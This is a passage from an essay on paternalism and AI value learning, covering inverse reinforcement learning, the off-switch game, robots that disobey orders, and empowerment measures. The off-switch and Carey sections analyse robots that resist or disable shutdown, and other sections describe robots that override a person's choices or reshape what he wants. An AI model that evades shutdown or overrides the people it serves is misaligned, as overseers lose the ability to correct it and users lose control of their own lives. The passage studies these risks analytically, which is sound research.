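The different views' scores have no common scale, so ten points on one view can't be assumed to equal ten points on another. If people who hold the family-centred view think far more is at stake, she might have to multiply all its scores by ten, even though she finds the view no more convincing than before. Telling only the son would then score 23, ahead of asking Mrs Han at 19. The multiplier could be far larger for the view of parents who refuse a blood transfusion because they fear their child's damnation, and a doctor who gave that view even a small probability might have to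 let the child die.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest rescaling views that have no common scale so that the scores on each have the same variance. This prevents one view from winning just because its scores are larger numbers. But it also gives a view on which the choice hardly matters as much influence as one on which it matters enormously, which seems unfair to people who have more at stake.

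The overrider also supplies the probabilities. Mill might have put the chance that Indians were already fit to govern themselves at one in fifty. Even careful calculation from there would probably have led him to keep supporting the East India Company. Reading Roy's petition might have changed that estimate.

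## Inferring a person's good from what they do

Anyone who overrides people for their own good has to estimate what is good for them, and their behaviour is an obvious source of evidence. Someone who buys an opera ticket every month probably likes opera. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to turn this kind of inference into a method called value learning, in which a machine infers what people value from their behaviour, judgements or feedback, so that nobody has to write it all down in advance.

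### From behaviour to a reward function

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* uses a self-driving car to show why it is hard to write down everything people care about. Programmers could give the car a reward function, which states in numbers how good each outcome or action is, and let it find the way of driving that scores highest. But they would have to think of everything that matters on a road and decide exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from how people drive and looks for the reward function they seem to be following.

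The method has three steps:

1. The machine observes what a person does in various situations.
2. It assumes something about how well she chooses.
3. It searches for a reward function that would explain her behaviour if that assumption were true.

The simplest assumption is that she always picks the best option. A common alternative is that she is *noisily rational*, which means that she sometimes slips, but less often when more is at stake. The probability that she picks an option is then proportional to

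exp(value of the option / β)

where β measures how erratic she is. If β is close to zero, she almost always picks the best option, and if it is very large, she picks more or less at random.

Fatima loves loud music and refuses to wear earplugs. Suppose the concert hall offers her a discount for wearing them, and a machine sees her turn down €8 and accept €12. If she always picks what is best for her, hearing the music without earplugs must be worth between €8 and €12 to her.

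### Many reward functions, one set of choices

Before the hall offered any discounts, the machine's only evidence was that Fatima left her earplugs out. That would have been her best choice whether the bare sound was worth one cent to her or €1,000. It would even have been a best choice if nothing mattered to her, because all her options would then have the same value, zero.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified a central difficulty in that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. They suggested rules of thumb for choosing among them. According to The Gradient, these rules favour rewards that make the person's actual choice clearly better than the next best one, and small rewards that are zero in most situations. The rules select a reward function, but it may not match what the person values.

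More data doesn't always help, because several reward functions can fit even infinite data equally well, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. More *varied* data is often better. With the discounts, for example, each new price narrows the range of what the bare sound could be worth. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that, for people who choose by a certain noisy rule, a machine can resolve the ambiguity if it sees them pursue the same rewards in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience.

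Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. If the machine doubles every number in Fatima's reward function, her best choice is still the same.

### What she wants and how she errs

So far the machine has assumed that Fatima chooses well. Her friend Rob, who once hid her car keys to keep her from a concert, thinks she doesn't. Suppose he is right that she cares a great deal about her hearing, and that wearing earplugs would be worth €15 to her, but that at the door she craves the full sound so much that she overvalues it by €25. She will then act as if leaving the earplugs out were worth €10, so she will turn down €8 to wear them and accept €12, as before.

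Her choices reveal only a sum:

what the bare sound is worth to her + how much she overvalues it = about €10

The two numbers could be 10 and 0, in which case Rob should leave her alone, or −15 and 25, in which case he is right about her. No discount the hall could offer would show which pair is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't rule out any account of what a person wants, even for a machine that can predict what she would do in every situation. They describe a person as a reward function R, which is what she wants, paired with a *planner* p, which turns what she wants into what she does and contains all her biases. The machine observes only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any reward function, there is a planner that would produce exactly this behaviour from it.

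The obvious reply is that many of these accounts are ridiculous, and the machine should choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that this doesn't work. They measure how complex an account is by the length of the shortest computer program that can generate it. Any account of Fatima has to reproduce everything she does, so none can be much shorter than a full description of her behaviour. Three silly accounts are hardly any longer than that:

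- Nothing matters to her, and she just happens to behave this way.
- Whatever she does is exactly what she wants at that moment.
- She hates everything she does, and always picks the worst option.

We can also turn any sensible account of Fatima's behaviour into its opposite by reversing everything she values and then reversing how she chooses, so that she always aims for whatever is worst by her new values. Her behaviour stays the same, and the program needs little more than two extra minus signs. A machine that prefers simple explanations therefore can't tell what she wants from the reverse.

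These proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since a rigged language can make any account short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true account of a person is much more complex than the silly ones. This is plausible, because a true account would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it seems to matter less when she is buying wine. The argument about reversing everything doesn't depend on this conjecture.

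Yet people work out what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these assumptions normative because nobody could derive them from observation alone. The economists who looked for a rational chooser inside each person were also relying on a normative assumption. But people don't share all of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A machine built by Rob might therefore classify some behaviour as a mistake when a machine built by Fatima would not.

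The machine could sensibly ask Fatima whether she regards her craving as a mistake, but her answer is also behavior, and to interpret it the machine must assume something about how honest she is and how well she knows herself. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's views of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

Looking inside a person's head might be more useful than only watching what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is playing very confidently. She stays in. Perhaps she wants his money and is going by the odds. Or perhaps she wants Bob, infers from his confidence that he has the better hand, and is letting him win to flatter him. The two desires are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to stay in. If we could read her reasoning like a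 computer program, we might see whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would first need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and those parts aren't labelled.

In practice, researchers choose a model of how people err and hope it is close enough. But Skalse and Abate (2024) showed mathematically in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward function the machine infers. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of errors.

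### Serving someone whose aims you don't know

A machine that can't be sure what someone wants might do better to remain unsure and act accordingly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines this way in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, based on three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is what people do.

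*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) turned this idea into a mathematical game, which Russell now calls an assistance game. A person and a machine play to maximize the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each reward function she might have and revises these probabilities as it sees what she does.

The person in an assistance game has a reason to teach the machine, unlike someone it merely watches. For example, Otto, an 84-year-old widower who lives with a care robot, goes into the kitchen wanting either tea or soup, which the robot considers equally likely. He needs the kettle for tea, but for soup he is equally happy to use the kettle or a saucepan. When he reaches for the kettle, the robot's probability that he wants tea rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because he would always use the kettle for tea but only half the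 time for soup. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves more generally that if an action serves two goals equally well, a robot that treats it as ordinary behaviour can't become certain of the goal from seeing it, however rational the person is. But Otto wants the robot to get this right, so he can hold up a teabag to show that he wants tea.

### Why a machine would let someone switch it off

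A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the goal would change this. In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. U may be positive or negative, and the robot doesn't know which. It has three options:

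- It can act at once, which is worth U to her.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell her what it plans to do and wait, so that she can either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose she knows what U is and chooses rationally. If U is positive, she lets the robot go ahead and gets U. If U is negative, she switches it off and gets 0. She always gets whichever is larger, so on average waiting is worth

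E[max(U, 0)]

where E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible, weighted by probability. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U] and E[max(U, 0)] ≥ 0

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right sides are the values of acting at once and of switching off. So waiting is never worse than either. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, because the robot then learns from the person's decision. As the robot becomes more certain, the advantage of waiting shrinks to zero.

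The argument depends on the person choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say that it would be irresponsible to show her a big red off switch. To cover people in between, they assume that the person is noisily rational and that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

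σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here r measures how strongly her decision responds to the true value of U, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from her knowledge. The second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. The robot should wait if it knows little and she chooses well, but not if it knows a lot and she chooses badly. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any kind of irrationality.

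Making a robot as uncertain as possible would ensure that it defers to people, but it would then be of little use to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. They also admit that in their game the robot can learn about U only from the person. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn U, and then decide for itself.

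### Otto's walk to the lake

In the off-switch game, a person may override a machine. The same arithmetic can be adapted to a machine that may override a person, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not propose this adaptation.

Otto likes to walk to the lake by himself. If his balance is good that day, the walk is worth +10 to him. If it is bad, he may well fall, and the walk is worth −20. The robot thinks there is a 0.6 probability of a good day and a 0.4 probability of a bad one. Otto can feel which it is, but with probability *e* he makes the wrong choice anyway, either staying in on a good day or going out on a bad one. The robot can leave the decision to him, lock the front door, or take him to the lake whether he wants to go or not. On average, these options are worth:

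- Leaving it to him: 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e
- Locking the door: 0
- Taking him: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Taking him is never the best option. If he never makes mistakes, leaving it to him is worth 6, which is E[max(U, 0)] again. Locking the door is better only if 6 − 14e is negative, so *e* must be more than 3/7, or about 43 per cent. A coin toss would be wrong half the time, so Otto has to do only slightly better than that for the robot to leave the decision to him.

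The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If a fall would probably kill Otto, and a walk on a bad day were worth −200, leaving the decision to him would be worth 6 − 86e, so the robot should lock the door if he gets more than about 7 per cent of these decisions wrong. The calculation also leaves out Otto's interest in running his own life. If making the decision himself is worth another 2 to him, the original threshold rises from 3/7 to 4/7, and the robot should leave him alone even if he is wrong slightly more than half the time.

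So the robot needs to know *e*, and it can't learn this just by watching Otto. Suppose it has a sensor that measures his balance, and over a year it sees him go out on 90 per cent of good days and 10 per cent of bad ones. The natural explanation is that walks are worth what we supposed and that he chooses wrongly 10 per cent of the time. But the robot could also reverse everything, as Armstrong and Mindermann do. On the reversed account, a walk is worth −10 on a good day and +20 on a bad day, and Otto chooses wrongly 90 per cent of the time. Both accounts predict exactly the same walks, but they recommend different things:

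| Option | Natural account (e = 0.1) | Reversed account (e = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it to him | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| Lock the door | 0 | 0 |
| Take him to the lake | −2 | 2 |

On the reversed account, the robot should march him to the lake every morning.

Nobody would believe this, because old men don't enjoy falling over. But we know that from our knowledge of people in general, and the robot can't learn it from the record of Otto's walks. In other cases, both accounts are believable. Suppose Otto goes out on every bad day as well as every good one. He may be underestimating the danger, in which case he makes a mistake on each bad day and the robot has a reason to lock the door. Or he may prefer risking a fall to sitting indoors, in which case he makes no mistakes.

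Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from results like these that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from him. They define a machine as overriding someone's reward function when it puts him in a situation where his own behaviour serves that function badly. This definition is too broad, since it includes a robot that merely fails to cure Otto of his mistakes. They acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet capture self-determination.

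Their definition does point to another danger, that a machine might change what Otto wants. If the robot gives even a small probability to the idea that whatever he ends up wanting is what is good for him, it may calculate that its best option is to make him want something very easy to provide, such as an armchair. Otto would then be sincerely content, just as Martin would be sincerely grateful if the God Machine made him so.

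### When a machine should disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied a longer game in which a person gives a robot an order each round and the robot decides whether to follow it. The person knows what she wants but sometimes gives a bad order. One kind of robot always obeys, while another estimates what she wants from all her orders so far and does whatever is best by that estimate.

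Milli and colleagues proved that if the second robot has a correct model of the person and makes the best use of her orders, it will do at least as well as the obedient one on average, and better unless she is perfectly rational. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying her. If Otto has asked for sugar in his coffee every day for a year and one morning asks for salt, a robot that has kept track will probably do him more good by passing the sugar.

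In simulations without real people, the robot chose among ten actions, each with ten features the person might care about. As the robot learned her preferences, it obeyed less, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. The more erratic the person was, the more the robot eventually gained from using its own judgement, although it took longer to learn what she wanted.

These results changed when the robot's model was wrong. If the model left out things the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Suppose that Otto's wife's grave is beside the lake, and the robot's model includes his balance, the weather and the length of the walk, but not the grave. The robot will have to treat many of his walks in the rain as mistakes. Including irrelevant features did much less harm. If the model includes the colour of the front door,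 which Otto doesn't care about, the robot will obey him more than it needs to, but it can still learn what he wants.

Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now, and that designers include too many features rather than too few. They also propose a test in which the robot obeys the first few orders, say ten, whatever it calculates. It then checks, for each order, whether it would have obeyed if it had seen no others. With a good model, it nearly always would have, because almost any single order makes sense for somebody. If it often wouldn't have, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test helped when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

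People could use a similar test. If Rob can't make sense of most of what Fatima does, he has little reason to trust his view that she is wrong about earplugs.

### A machine that is wrong and certain

A robot can pass this test and still be badly wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can't distinguish two actions, one good and one bad, and always performs the bad one. If Otto's robot can't tell his coat from his dressing gown, it will treat them as one garment. Every morning it will correctly predict that he is going to ask for that garment, conclude that it understands him perfectly, and hand him the dressing gown when he wants his coat.

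Carey also shows how a more serious error can make an off switch useless. In his first game, a risky action is worth 2 to the person half the time and −50 the other half, while a safe action is always worth 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers made a sign error that makes the robot count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. A faulty robot always takes the risky action because it expects a payoff of either 2 or 54. The person therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since she can never gain more than 2, she would be better off without the robot.

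Letting the robot decide whether to obey a person's order to stop doesn't help. The faulty robot is certain that it is doing her good, so her order gives it no reason to stop. The proof that waiting is never worse relies on the robot's beliefs being sound, and here they aren't. It does help if the programmers make the robot stop whenever she tells it to, whatever it calculates. She can then ask for the safe action and stop the robot if it does anything else, which makes the game worth 0.9 to her.

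Even this fails if the robot can avoid situations where she can stop it. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down, but then robots that work properly shut down too. He also considers compensating the robot for exactly what it would lose by shutting down. That works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot worse off, but not if avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit. He concludes that the robot needs a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even when everything else about the robot is wrong. The robot should also have no incentive to remove that module. He thinks this is feasible but doesn't show how to do it.

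Carey chose the numbers in these games, so they show only that such failures are possible. But people can be just as wrong and just as certain, as Samuel Cartwright was about runaway slaves, and any way of stopping such a person from overriding others has to work without his agreement.

### Underlying values and surface preferences

Otto's robot is imaginary, but many people already use assistants built on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, and these assistants often have to guess what their users want. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models learn people's underlying values or only their surface preferences. In the paper's example, the user of a healthcare assistant keeps choosing doctors who take the time to explain things, and all of them happen to be in family medicine. The assistant might infer that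 she wants explanations, or that she wants family doctors.

In the test, a model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices that one user has made between AI assistants. For example, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The researchers then swap the styles, and the model has to predict whether the user will prefer a harm-avoiding assistant that writes informally or a fair one that writes formally. If it predicts the first, it has based its prediction on the value rather than the style. The values included beneficence and justice, from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties, and benevolence and tradition, from Schwartz's list.

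The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in more than 100,000 trials. The models went by the underlying value 30 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, and every model scored below that. More examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the figure to 33 per cent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without that instruction lowered it to 25 per cent, apparently because the models' reasoning often focused on the surface features.

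The user's earlier choices fit both explanations perfectly, so they don't make either prediction wrong, and the overall figure doesn't show that the models misread the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns wants and errors rather than values and styles, but the difficulty is similar, because the model has to add an assumption that the choices don't contain. These models mostly assumed that the user was choosing by style. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that this is sometimes reasonable, since values are harder to detect than style and don't always guide people's choices.

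The result with explicit instructions is more worrying, because the models had the assumption they needed and still usually went by the style. They did well when the researchers told them which values the options embodied, so they seem to have had trouble working out the value from the choices. People may find this difficult too. The volunteers who checked the material predicted the user's choice correctly 91 per cent of the time, but they had an easier task than the models because the researchers had told them what the user valued.

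All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The surface preferences may also not all have been shallow. One was for an assistant that adapts to its user over one that always behaves the same way. Otto might have good reasons to care about this difference, since a consistent robot is easier to live with.

A care robot that can lock a person's door could do a lot of harm if it learned only surface patterns in their behavior. Suppose it rained on all the days when Otto's balance was poor, and he stayed in on each of them. The robot might learn that he prefers to stay in when it rains, when he actually cares about not falling. It would then lock the door on a rainy day when his balance is good, and leave it unlocked on a dry day when he can hardly stand.

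## Protecting people's options instead of promoting their good

Otto's care robot couldn't tell from his behaviour alone what was good for him. It might do better to leave that question to him and protect his options. Similarly, an abbot who keeps the monastery gate unlocked doesn't need to know whether a monk would be happier outside.

### What a person is able to do

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the philosophical form of this proposal, the *capability approach*. It judges how someone is doing by what she is really able to do and be, rather than by what she owns or how contented she feels. People with the same resources can differ greatly in what they are able to do. A two-storey house is safe for someone with strong legs but not for an old man who falls on the stairs, and a library is little use to a woman who can't read.

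London and Heidari formalize the approach. In their model, a person's freedom is the set of ways of living open to her, given her resources, her abilities and the society she lives in. Her *real* freedom includes only those that give her at least a minimum of each of ten capabilities Nussbaum listed: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of the senses and imagination, emotions, practical reason, affiliation, relations with other species, play, and control over one's environment. She may choose to live below a minimum, for example by working very long hours, as long as she could do otherwise.

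For someone who starts with some real freedom, an action that affects her is permissible only if it meets two conditions:

1. It leaves her at least one way of living above all the minimums.
2. For each of the best lives she could have led, judged by her own values, it leaves her one that is at least as good.

Suppose the robot permanently closes the path to the lake. The first condition allows this because Otto can still live decently without the lake. The second forbids it if the lake is part of every life he would think best. But to apply the second condition, the robot has to know what Otto values, which is what it was trying to avoid. The first condition doesn't require that knowledge, but it protects very little, since the robot may take away any number of options as long as one decent life remains.

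### Measuring options in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a formal measure in 2005, which they called *empowerment*. It measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next:

empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

H(S) is how uncertain an observer is about what will happen, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. H(S | A) is how uncertain the observer would still be if she knew what the person did. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose among his actions.

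Suppose Otto's hall has four doors, leading to the kitchen, the bedroom, the garden and the lake path. If he is equally likely to use any of them, the observer needs two yes-or-no answers to find out where he will be, and none once she knows which door he took. His empowerment is therefore log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the robot locks two of the doors, his empowerment falls to 1 bit.

Otto has empowerment only if his choices affect where he ends up. If his wheelchair turns left or right at random whatever he tells it, he may reach either place, but his empowerment is zero. If it turns the wrong way 11 per cent of the time, his empowerment is about half a bit.

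### Helpers that don't know the goal

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards*, trained artificial helpers to widen the choices of another agent, the leader, without knowing the leader's goal. A helper learned by trial and error, and its reward was an estimate of how much choice the leader had, such as the number of positions the leader could reach within a certain number of steps.

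In one small grid, a door separated the leader from an apple and stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there, although their reward didn't include the apple. In another grid, the leader could reach the apple alone, but it lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. Some helpers measured the leader's future choices by counting only the positions it could reach in the next few steps. They blocked the corridor because the leader could reach few positions from a dead end. A longer horizon solved this problem, but it might not help a man who wants to enter a monastery for life, since he really will have fewer options inside.

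The helpers also did well in harder games. In one, two agents had to cooperate to collect apples, and the helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers shielded the leader from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's reward did. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this was because the leader's choice changes constantly, while its reward changes only when something goes wrong. For these games they used a simpler measure of choice, based on how unpredictable the leader's next move was. A leader that knows where it is going scores low on this measure, so in principle a helper could raise the score by keeping the leader undecided.

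Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, studied agents that have a task of their own but also weigh what they leave behind for others. In the basic version, the agent adds a term for other agents when it finishes:

total = α₁ × its own reward + α₂ × the expected value to others of how it leaves things

The numbers α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". The test world, inspired by the game Minecraft, has a factory with only one key. If the agent loses 2 points by putting the key back and whoever comes next gains 5 on average, an agent with an α₁ of 1 should put it back whenever α₂ is more than 0.4. Agents in the experiments ranged from self-centred to selfless, depending on their coefficients.

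In another version, the agent loses points for leaving others worse off than they were at the start but gains none for leaving them better off. This resembles a duty not to harm people without a duty to rescue them. None of these agents needs to know exactly what others want, but they do need probabilities for what others might value, so they still promote others' good as well as protecting their options.

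### Measuring the power of many people

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed a measure for a robot that serves a whole population. The robot doesn't guess which goal a person has. For each goal he might have, it estimates the probability V that he would achieve it, given his likely mistakes and how other people behave. With the settings they recommend, his power in bits is

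W = log₂(V₁² + V₂² + V₃² + …)

If Otto can be sure of reaching whichever of four places he chooses, his power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, as it was in the hall. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses with four different possible outcomes in total gives log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

To combine people at a given moment, the robot tries to make this total as high as possible:

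−(2^−W₁ + 2^−W₂ + …)

Suppose two people have 1 bit each, so the total is −(½ + ½) = −1. If the robot takes away one person's only bit, that person alone contributes −1, and the total stays below −1 however much power the other person gains. The formula therefore protects each person's last remaining choice between two options.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a simulation with one robot and one person, who was behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. They analysed conflicts between people only in theory.

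### Getting what you want and losing your options

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that protecting people's options is necessary even if machines do what people intend, because such machines can also change what people intend. People with simple, predictable wants are easier to satisfy, so a machine that serves people's intentions may gradually make their wants simpler. People may not notice, since they can feel in control when they aren't.

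Mitelut and colleagues simulated a person choosing 10,000 times among four options that were equally rewarding on average. Chance events kept changing how much he valued each option, but he went on using all four. The researchers then added an adviser, which recommended whatever seemed best for him and made that option slightly more valuable to him. The adviser's influence was one two-hundredth as large as that of the chance events, but he ended up choosing a single option almost every time. The researchers built that influence into the model, so the result isn't evidence about real people, but it does show that a small influence that keeps favouring the same option can matter more than much larger random ones.

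The simulated person also collected more reward than he had without the adviser, because he had come to value his one option so highly. He was better off by his own judgement, as Otto would be if the robot made him want nothing but an armchair. Mitelut and colleagues therefore propose that machines score *agency preservation* separately from reward. An action would lose points for each worthwhile goal it made harder for someone to reach, so a large gain on one goal couldn't easily make up for losing the others.

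It is less clear that a measure of options would detect this kind of loss. The man could still have chosen any of the four, so if each led to a different outcome, his empowerment would be 2 bits. A variant called *effective empowerment* is calculated from what a person actually does, not from the best use he could make of his actions. In this case it would fall almost to zero, but it would also be zero for someone who has tea every morning because he likes tea.

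### When more options are worse

More options can make it harder to get what one wants. Suppose Otto orders dinner by pressing a button, and is seven times as likely to press the button he wants as any one of the others. Heitzig and Potham work out how many options a robot should offer someone who makes mistakes, and for Otto their formula gives six. With six buttons he would get the dinner he wanted 7 times in 12, but with only two he would get it 7 times in 8, which many people would prefer.

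Other options are harmless but trivial. London and Heidari give the example of a voice-controlled speaker that lets people play music without reaching for their phones. The speaker gives them another option, but for many of them it does nothing to help them lead the lives they want.

Dangerous options are a more serious problem, because using them can destroy other options. Heitzig and Potham's robot would give someone the means to harm himself only if it believed he was rational enough and most probably wouldn't use them. It would therefore refuse painkillers to the seriously ill woman in Harris's example if it thought she would probably take a lethal dose.

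Counting future options can also make a robot very strict. Suppose Otto can do eight different things in a day, which is 3 bits, and a broken hip would leave him only two, or 1 bit, for the next hundred days. If the robot locks the front door, he can do four things today, or 2 bits. If the robot adds up the bits for each day, locking the door takes away 1 bit and a fall would take away 200, so it should lock the door whenever the chance of a fall is greater than one in 200.

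This is hard paternalism again because, as Feinberg saw, a person's future options are part of his good. A robot that locks Otto in to protect his options is still judging what is good for him, since it assumes that having more options later is better for him than going to the lake today.

Heitzig and Potham observe that the robot might even disable its own pause button if it thinks it is very helpful to someone, because that person could do less with the robot switched off. If it did this to Otto, he would have more options but no way to refuse the robot's help.

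### One person's options against another's

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to a bystander when an assistant helps somebody else. They generated 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, where a user and a bystander each tried to reach their own goals. One kind of assistant maximised the user's effective empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if his actions affected his future less than they would have with an assistant acting at random. The table shows how often this happened.

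| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows are too small to mean much, but the more powerful assistants did far less damage when they protected the user's options than when they served her goal. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-serving assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze him to remove it. The option-protecting assistant already expected him to move at random, so it had less reason to freeze him.

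In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left him there because the user never needed to go that way. This counts as disempowerment only because the assistant is being compared with one that moves boxes at random and might free him by accident. Compared with having no assistant, he lost nothing. The same disagreement arose over whether the man who walks past the pond harms the drowning child.

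One remedy is for the assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In a separate test, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer of her goals. Yang and colleagues gave the two people equal weight, and admit that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

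In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) try to derive a rule for such conflicts from general principles. They assume that everybody counts equally, that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement as long as the weaker one doesn't become the stronger, and that some losses are so serious that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. The resulting formula is very similar to the one from 2025.

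This answers the problem of weights, and it gives the right result for the father and his son, since the boy has much less power than the man hitting him. But it ignores who is in the wrong. If a burglar with few options robs a householder with many, he may move power from the stronger to the weaker, and a robot that considered only this would have a reason to help him. Heitzig and Potham could reply that burglary makes everyone less secure and so reduces people's power overall. That is probably true, but most people think the householder would have a complaint even if it were false.

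London and Heidari's second condition has the opposite fault of forbidding too much. A shopkeeper may lose the life she most wanted when someone opens a better shop next door, and the condition would forbid opening that shop even though nobody has wronged her. London and Heidari say that people are entitled to pursue only life plans that respect others' basic entitlements, which resolves the father's case but not that of the two shopkeepers.

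### Which options count

A measure that only counts outcomes assigns log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, to a choice among fifty brands of toothpaste and 1 bit to a woman's choice between leaving a violent husband and staying, though nobody thinks the toothpaste matters more. One of Heitzig and Potham's (2026) principles is that a person's power depends on how achievable his possible goals are, not on which goals they are.

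The total also depends on how the designer divides up goals. If she replaces "tea" with "tea in the blue cup" and "tea in the green cup", Otto gains an option although nothing in his kitchen has changed. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list of possible goals from what language models have learned about the goals people generally have. That would save designers from deciding what people *should* want, but it might leave out an unusual goal, such as visiting a particular grave. Somebody would still have to decide when two goals are the same.

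Nussbaum's list puts the woman's freedom to leave above the toothpaste, but it does so by stating what matters in a human life. London and Heidari base the minimums on an interest they think everybody shares, in being able to form, pursue and revise a life plan, and they deny that the minimums depend on anyone's conception of the good life. Most people probably do have this interest, but not everyone thinks it should be protected to the same degree. An abbot may believe that a monk who has taken his vows should no longer be able to revise his plan, and populations that rank conformity above independent thought may agree with him.

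Mitelut and colleagues are more open about relying on a view of the good. They count only goals that promote well-being, and suggest using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a working definition of well-being.

A short list of this kind is still easier to agree on than a complete account of how to live. People who disagree about how Otto should spend his days can mostly agree that he should be able to leave his house and stay healthy, both of which are on Nussbaum's list. On a day when he can hardly stand, the robot may be unable to protect both, and the list doesn't rank them.

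## Learning one standard from people who disagree

Otto's robot serves only one person, but a company that builds a language model has to decide how the model will treat millions of people, who disagree about how much it should interfere.

Suppose Ines has an assistant that can make payments for her. She tells it to send €5,000 to a man she has met only online, who says he needs an operation. The assistant could make the payment without intervening, warn her that this looks like a common fraud and pay if she still wants to, or block the payment by having her bank refuse it. Only blocking overrides her. The company asks 100 people what the assistant should do:

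- 55 rank not intervening first, warning second and blocking last.
- 45 rank warning first, blocking second and not intervening last.

### How comparisons become a score

Companies rarely collect full rankings like these. They more often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes as a technique that all the leading laboratories use. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the usual steps:

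1. A language model writes several answers to the same request.
2. People called annotators look at two answers at a time and pick the better one.
3. The company trains a second program, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score that predicts the annotators' choices.
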